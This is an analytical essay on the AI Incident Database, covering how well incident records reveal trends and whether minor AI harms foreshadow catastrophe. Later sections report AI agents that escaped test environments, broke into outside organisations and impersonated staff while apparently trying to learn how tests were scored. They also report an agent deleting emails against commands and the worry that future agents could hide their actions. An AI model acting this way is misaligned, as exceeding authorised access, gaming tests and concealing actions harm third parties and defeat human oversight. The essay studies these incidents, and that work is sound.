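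That conclusion depends almost entirely on OpenAI's reported results. The researchers estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad responses, so the estimated harm per conversation is that share. It fell from 60% to about 33% because OpenAI reported better results for its newer models. The trend could be different if other companies' chatbots did not improve in the same way. The researchers acknowledge this and note that many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion chatbots that may behave differently from ChatGPT.

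The second paper, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests whether AIID records can reveal a trend without such outside data. It borrows from methods health agencies use to track epidemics when case counts are incomplete. It defines six phases for a type of incident: unobserved, rare, expanding rapidly, "endemic" (a steady part of life) without effective controls, endemic with effective controls, and rare again because controls work.

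They compared 75 self-driving incidents from the AIID with the collision reports that companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The two sources hardly agreed. Statistical methods assigned them the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. Some of the mismatch may reflect differences in scope, because the AIID cases also included Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. But the AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions, so most collisions were missing from the database.

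AIID incidents per mile driven trended downward, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so these data do not establish that the cars became safer. The AIID series ended in "rapid expansion" in February 2025, but the mileage data stopped in November 2024, and the label may reflect only the growing number of cars. Mengesha and colleagues had a firmer basis for their finding because they started from mandatory crash reports.

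Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better than the statistics. By reading the AIID reports, they identified Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. However, they read the reports themselves and did not test an independent panel. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, but whether companies do so is part of what a risk estimate should show. They acknowledge that they found changes in deployment rather than in the underlying risk.

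There were no official records of deepfakes to check against, so the researchers used the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to represent exposure, and Google searches to adjust for media attention. They found a lasting rise in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged, and it remained when they varied their settings. But GitHub popularity measures interest in the tools, not how many deepfakes people make. The label was also partly a judgement. The full six-phase rules classified the later period as "endemic mitigated", but the researchers called it "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

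Readers may miss such qualifications. Early in 2026, Atherton wrote on the AIID's blog that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale.

Rates of deliberate harm are especially hard to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attempts usually go unreported. The researchers' method also requires an analyst to name the harm in advance, and they say it will not identify new ways AI causes harm.

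## Whether the founders and editors connect everyday incidents to catastrophe

Crash rates and deepfake counts measure harms that people already recognise, but they don't show whether those harms are related to a disaster that kills thousands. McGregor has publicly connected the two at least twice, in a newspaper interview and in the opening of a research paper. Two publications from Georgetown's CSET use the AIID's records to examine the question in more detail, but their authors do not represent the database.

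### McGregor's comparison with pollution

The interview appeared in the *Independent* in April 2025. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (Cuthbertson, 2025) attributes the idea of an "AI Pearl Harbor" to Mario Herger, a technology trends researcher. Herger predicted in 2021 that people would prioritise AI safety only after an attack in which AI killed thousands or stole hundreds of billions of euros from a government. McGregor gave the example of a paralysing attack "against all networked computer systems in the world in parallel". Cuthbertson added that this would probably require a kind of AI that did not yet exist.

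McGregor also said that neglect could lead to disaster, and compared AI with industrialisation. Oil spills, acid rain and polluted rivers became symbols that moved people to act, and he wanted the database to do the same for AI. He hoped that recording history as it happens would steer society to a better future "without a need for learning from a Pearl Harbor moment".

On this view, an everyday incident can help prevent a catastrophe even if the two have different technical causes. For example, anger about a wrongful arrest could lead to laws, auditors and safety teams that make a worldwide cyberattack less likely.

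The comparison works less well for sudden disasters. Pollution usually builds up over years, which leaves time to respond, while a parallel attack could do most of its damage before anyone understood it. Oil spills were also serious disasters themselves, so environmental history partly supports Herger's pessimism. McGregor was expressing a hope and gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. In the same interview, he said AI systems become safer to use each year, even as people find new uses for them and malicious actors learn to exploit them.

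In 2022, Pittaras and McGregor opened their paper on the GMF taxonomy by warning that the dangers of AI could shape the future of the human species. They listed research on existential risk, including work on teaching AI human preferences, on systems that learn goals their designers did not intend, and on superintelligence. They then presented the study of real incidents as a neglected direction for the same field.

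They assert this connection without arguing for it. They then describe more ordinary benefits: researchers would find open problems, policymakers could regulate the most damaging systems, and companies could recognise failures that others had already experienced. Their material could be used to build an argument, because some of the technical causes they label are very general. "Concept drift", for example, means that the world has changed and what a system learned no longer holds. It could affect a shopping site or the controller of a power grid. But the argument would need evidence that the same causes operate in small and large failures, and annotators were sure of fewer than half of their labels.

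More recently, McGregor has stressed how much incidents differ from each other. In June 2026, he wrote that three of them had "profoundly different causative factors": a camera that read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and face-swapping software that fooled a bank's identity check.

Atherton, the lead editor, appears to have taken no public position on whether everyday incidents are connected to catastrophe. No post on the AI Incident Database's blog from July 2021 to August 2026 mentions catastrophic or existential risk in its title. Most of Atherton's posts are roundups of new incidents. In the summer 2026 roundup, Atherton groups incidents by theme and warns readers not to treat the size of a group as a measure of how often that harm occurs, but does not discuss whether small incidents foreshadow large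 ones.

### From a bus advertisement to a missile exchange

Arnold and Toner's *AI Accidents* (2021) supplies some of the missing steps between everyday incidents and catastrophe. It describes fictional disasters, most based on real events, and uses the AIID as a source for two of them. Arnold and Toner had both helped with the AIID's early development and thanked McGregor for feedback, but they took sole responsibility for their views.

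In Incident 36, an automated system in China mistook a face on a bus advertisement for a jaywalking pedestrian. In Arnold and Toner's hypothetical version, a company teaches its driverless taxis to brake when they recognise a face near the windscreen, and sends the update to every taxi at once. Buses in several American cities then carry advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour. The taxis mistake the printed face for a pedestrian, stop short near buses, and cause thousands of collisions.

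Incident 27 is a Soviet false alarm from September 1983. A new early warning system registered sunlight reflected off clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the computer and did not pass on a warning that could have led to a retaliatory attack. In the fictional version, an American missile defence system registers glare over the Bering Strait as a series of launches and automatically fires interceptors. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a strike.

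The error in each story is the same as in the real incident, but the system has more power to act on it. Confusing a picture with a person embarrasses somebody when the computer controls a public screen, but causes crashes when it controls the brakes of a whole fleet. Minor incidents are therefore worth studying, because an engineer who reads about a harmless error can ask what it would do in a system with more power to act.

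Arnold and Toner list five factors that make severe accidents more likely:

- **Competitive pressure:** organisations rush out faulty systems, or cut back on testing and training, to keep up with rivals. Their example is the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus.
- **Complexity:** an error spreads through parts that depend on each other in ways nobody fully understands.
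- **Speed:** the system acts before a person can intervene.
- **Untrained or distracted users:** people trust the system too much or stop watching it.
- **Many instances:** a single flaw affects every copy of the system.

The taxi story depends mainly on the number of copies, and the missile story on speed. Neither shows how likely such a disaster is. Arnold and Toner chose incidents that they could extend into disasters, and many others in the database would not lead to one. They also drew on events closer to the fictional ones. For the taxis, they cite a driver's complaint that a car kept braking for something it identified as a person. For the missiles, they cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

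### Capability and harm

Four years later, in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) looked for patterns across hundreds of incidents. She identified six ways AI leads to harm, three intentional and three unintentional.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that create nude images of people without their consent |
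| Misuse | A user turns the system to a harmful purpose | Voice software that forum users employed to put hateful words in celebrities' mouths |
| Attack | Somebody exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or produces biased output | Software in Arkansas that wrongly cut disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failure of oversight | People do not catch or overrule the system's errors | British visa cancellations after software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious |
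| Integration harm | The system works but does not suit its setting | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff erratic hours |

Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated. Because CSET had not chosen those at random, she checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 AIID incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200, more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one.

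She writes in her summary that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Her evidence is a set of cases in which simple, single-purpose systems did serious harm. She did not calculate a correlation, which would have required a score for each system's capability and a measure of how much people used it. In her discussion she makes the more modest claim that a system's tendency to cause harm is "not always tied to its capabilities", and argues that how people design, test and govern a system matters more. The cases support that claim well. They are also a good objection to policies that judge a system's danger by the computing power used to train it, since those policies would miss the Arkansas software.

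But these findings cannot show that capability is unimportant for catastrophic harm. Simple systems have been used for longer and in many more places, so they may cause most incidents even if a more capable system could do far more damage in a single incident. The Starbucks software made life harder for many workers, but it could not have broken into another company's computers. Hoffmann also expected new capabilities to bring new kinds of failure. She thanked Atherton for comments on a draft, which does not mean he agreed with it.

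### AI agents that broke into outside systems

Less than a year after Hoffmann's report, AI systems did break into other companies' computers. AI companies test whether their models can find and exploit security weaknesses, usually in closed environments. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of such an environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

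Anthropic then checked its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins at three organisations. The public rarely knows both how often an AI system was run and how often it failed, as it does here. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. In its September assessment of all four, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to conceal what they did.

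The editors catalogued these cases as full incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) covers the Hugging Face break-in and has 12 reports attached. Each of the four Anthropic cases has its own number, and the editors attached an abridged version of the September assessment to all four. Separate entries preserve an important difference. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026), one model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was probably real, while in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1629* (2026), another stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

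All of these cases qualified because they affected real organisations. If the same attempts had stayed inside the test environments, the editors' exclusions would probably have kept them out of the database, so it may miss the mildest warnings of this kind of failure. The database also depended on the companies to disclose the incidents. Anthropic's went back as far as April, but the earliest date the editors could record was 30 July, when the company announced them.

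The break-ins are strong evidence that capability changes the kind of harm AI can do, since an older chatbot could not have carried them out. Yet the closest thing to a global catastrophe in the database is the 1983 false alarm, which came from primitive software. A very large disaster could happen in at least two ways. People can give too much authority to an unreliable system, even one with little capability, or a capable system can gain access that nobody meant to give it. Most of the AIID's older records, and most of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, are relevant to the first. Until 2026 the database had much less evidence about the second.

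### Shared causes

The Hugging Face case also somewhat supports the idea that small and large failures can share a cause. Arnold and Toner described "reward hacking", in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. One of their examples is a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire to earn points. Agents that attack another company to find out how a test is scored seem to have a similar problem, with far more serious results.

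Anthropic has begun to study whether a habit of petty cheating can grow into more dangerous behaviour. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), by the end of August the company had identified two alignment failures behind break-ins involving its own models. To investigate how these failures arise, its researchers trained a large model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. The experiment can show whether cheating can escalate in this way, but it cannot establish that the models in the real break-ins developed the same way, because the researchers set out to create a misaligned model.

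The AIID's own entries give less information about causes. In his summer roundup, Atherton grouped the Hugging Face break-in with Incident 1542, in which an AI agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta safety researcher's emails despite her commands to stop. In both cases, agents went beyond what people had authorised. But the agent in Incident 1542 may have misunderstood or lost track of its instructions, while those in the Hugging Face break-in were apparently seeking information about a test. Atherton grouped the incidents by theme and does not suggest that they have a common cause.

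### Whether a first catastrophe would look familiar

Arnold and Toner note that even extreme accidents, such as the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl meltdown, can seem predictable and preventable afterwards. A first AI catastrophe would probably seem that way too. The database has more than 1,800 entries, so somebody could find an earlier incident that resembled almost any disaster. Picking out the right incident beforehand is harder, and McGregor accepts that safety workers may fail to prevent a new kind of harm the first time.

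In April 2025 McGregor described a parallel attack on the world's computers, which seemed a distant prospect at the time. Fifteen months later, hundreds of agents together attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. The agents compromised only a small number of organisations and Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so the attack was far smaller than the one McGregor described. But it gives anyone assessing his scenario a real case to study, and more have followed. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added Incident 1828, in which agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff.

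Future cases may leave less evidence. Globaia, which maintains a curated timeline of AI failures, links to METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the agents and relays the concern that a later group of agents could hide what it did. If that happens, the worst incidents might be the least likely to enter a database that relies on public reports.

### What an absence of catastrophes would prove

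The AIID contains well over a thousand incidents and no obvious catastrophe, though whether it contains none depends on how one assigns blame. The 737 MAX crashes and the American strike on an Iranian primary school (Incident 1492) both fell well short of thousands of deaths. The strike killed about 120 children, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), and the role of AI in it is disputed.

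Two other entries are harder to rule out as catastrophes. Incident 672 concerns Lavender, an AI system that reportedly directed Israeli strikes on Gaza with a high rate of civilian casualties. The war has killed tens of thousands of people, but no reliable public count exists of the deaths that resulted from Lavender's recommendations. Incident 1546 is the reported failure of Google's alerts for an earthquake in Turkey that killed more than 50,000 people. Nobody knows how many of them a warning would have saved. The count of catastrophes is therefore zero only if an incident must have clear evidence that AI caused thousands of deaths to qualify.

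Suppose the database contains no catastrophes. If every incident had the same probability *p* of being catastrophic, the chance of seeing none in *n* incidents would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*. For the 1,200 incidents in the database in late 2025, the limit is 0.25% per incident. At 400 new incidents a year, that limit would allow an average of up to one catastrophe a year.

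A larger database hardly changes the result. Atherton began the November 2025 batch at Incident 1254, and the numbering reached 1828 a year later, so the database now grows by about 550 incidents a year. The upper limit falls to 0.16% per incident, but at that growth rate it is still 0.9 catastrophes a year. If Lavender counts as a catastrophe, the limit rises to 0.26%, or about 1.4 a year. These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower.

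The calculation also assumes that the incidents are a random sample, which they are not. Atherton, for example, added a cluster of incidents after noticing manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and working backwards through the local press. Journalists would almost certainly report a catastrophe with a known AI cause, but they miss most small harms, so catastrophes probably make up a smaller share of all AI harms than of the incidents in the database.

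The assumption that AI systems do not change is a more serious problem, and it makes the record look too reassuring. We can learn almost nothing about what hundreds of cooperating agents might do from a wrongly announced graduate or an invented legal citation. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's summer roundup, only 11 were in the group for AI agents and cybersecurity. Finding no catastrophe among those 11 would be consistent with a chance of catastrophe as high as 24% per incident.
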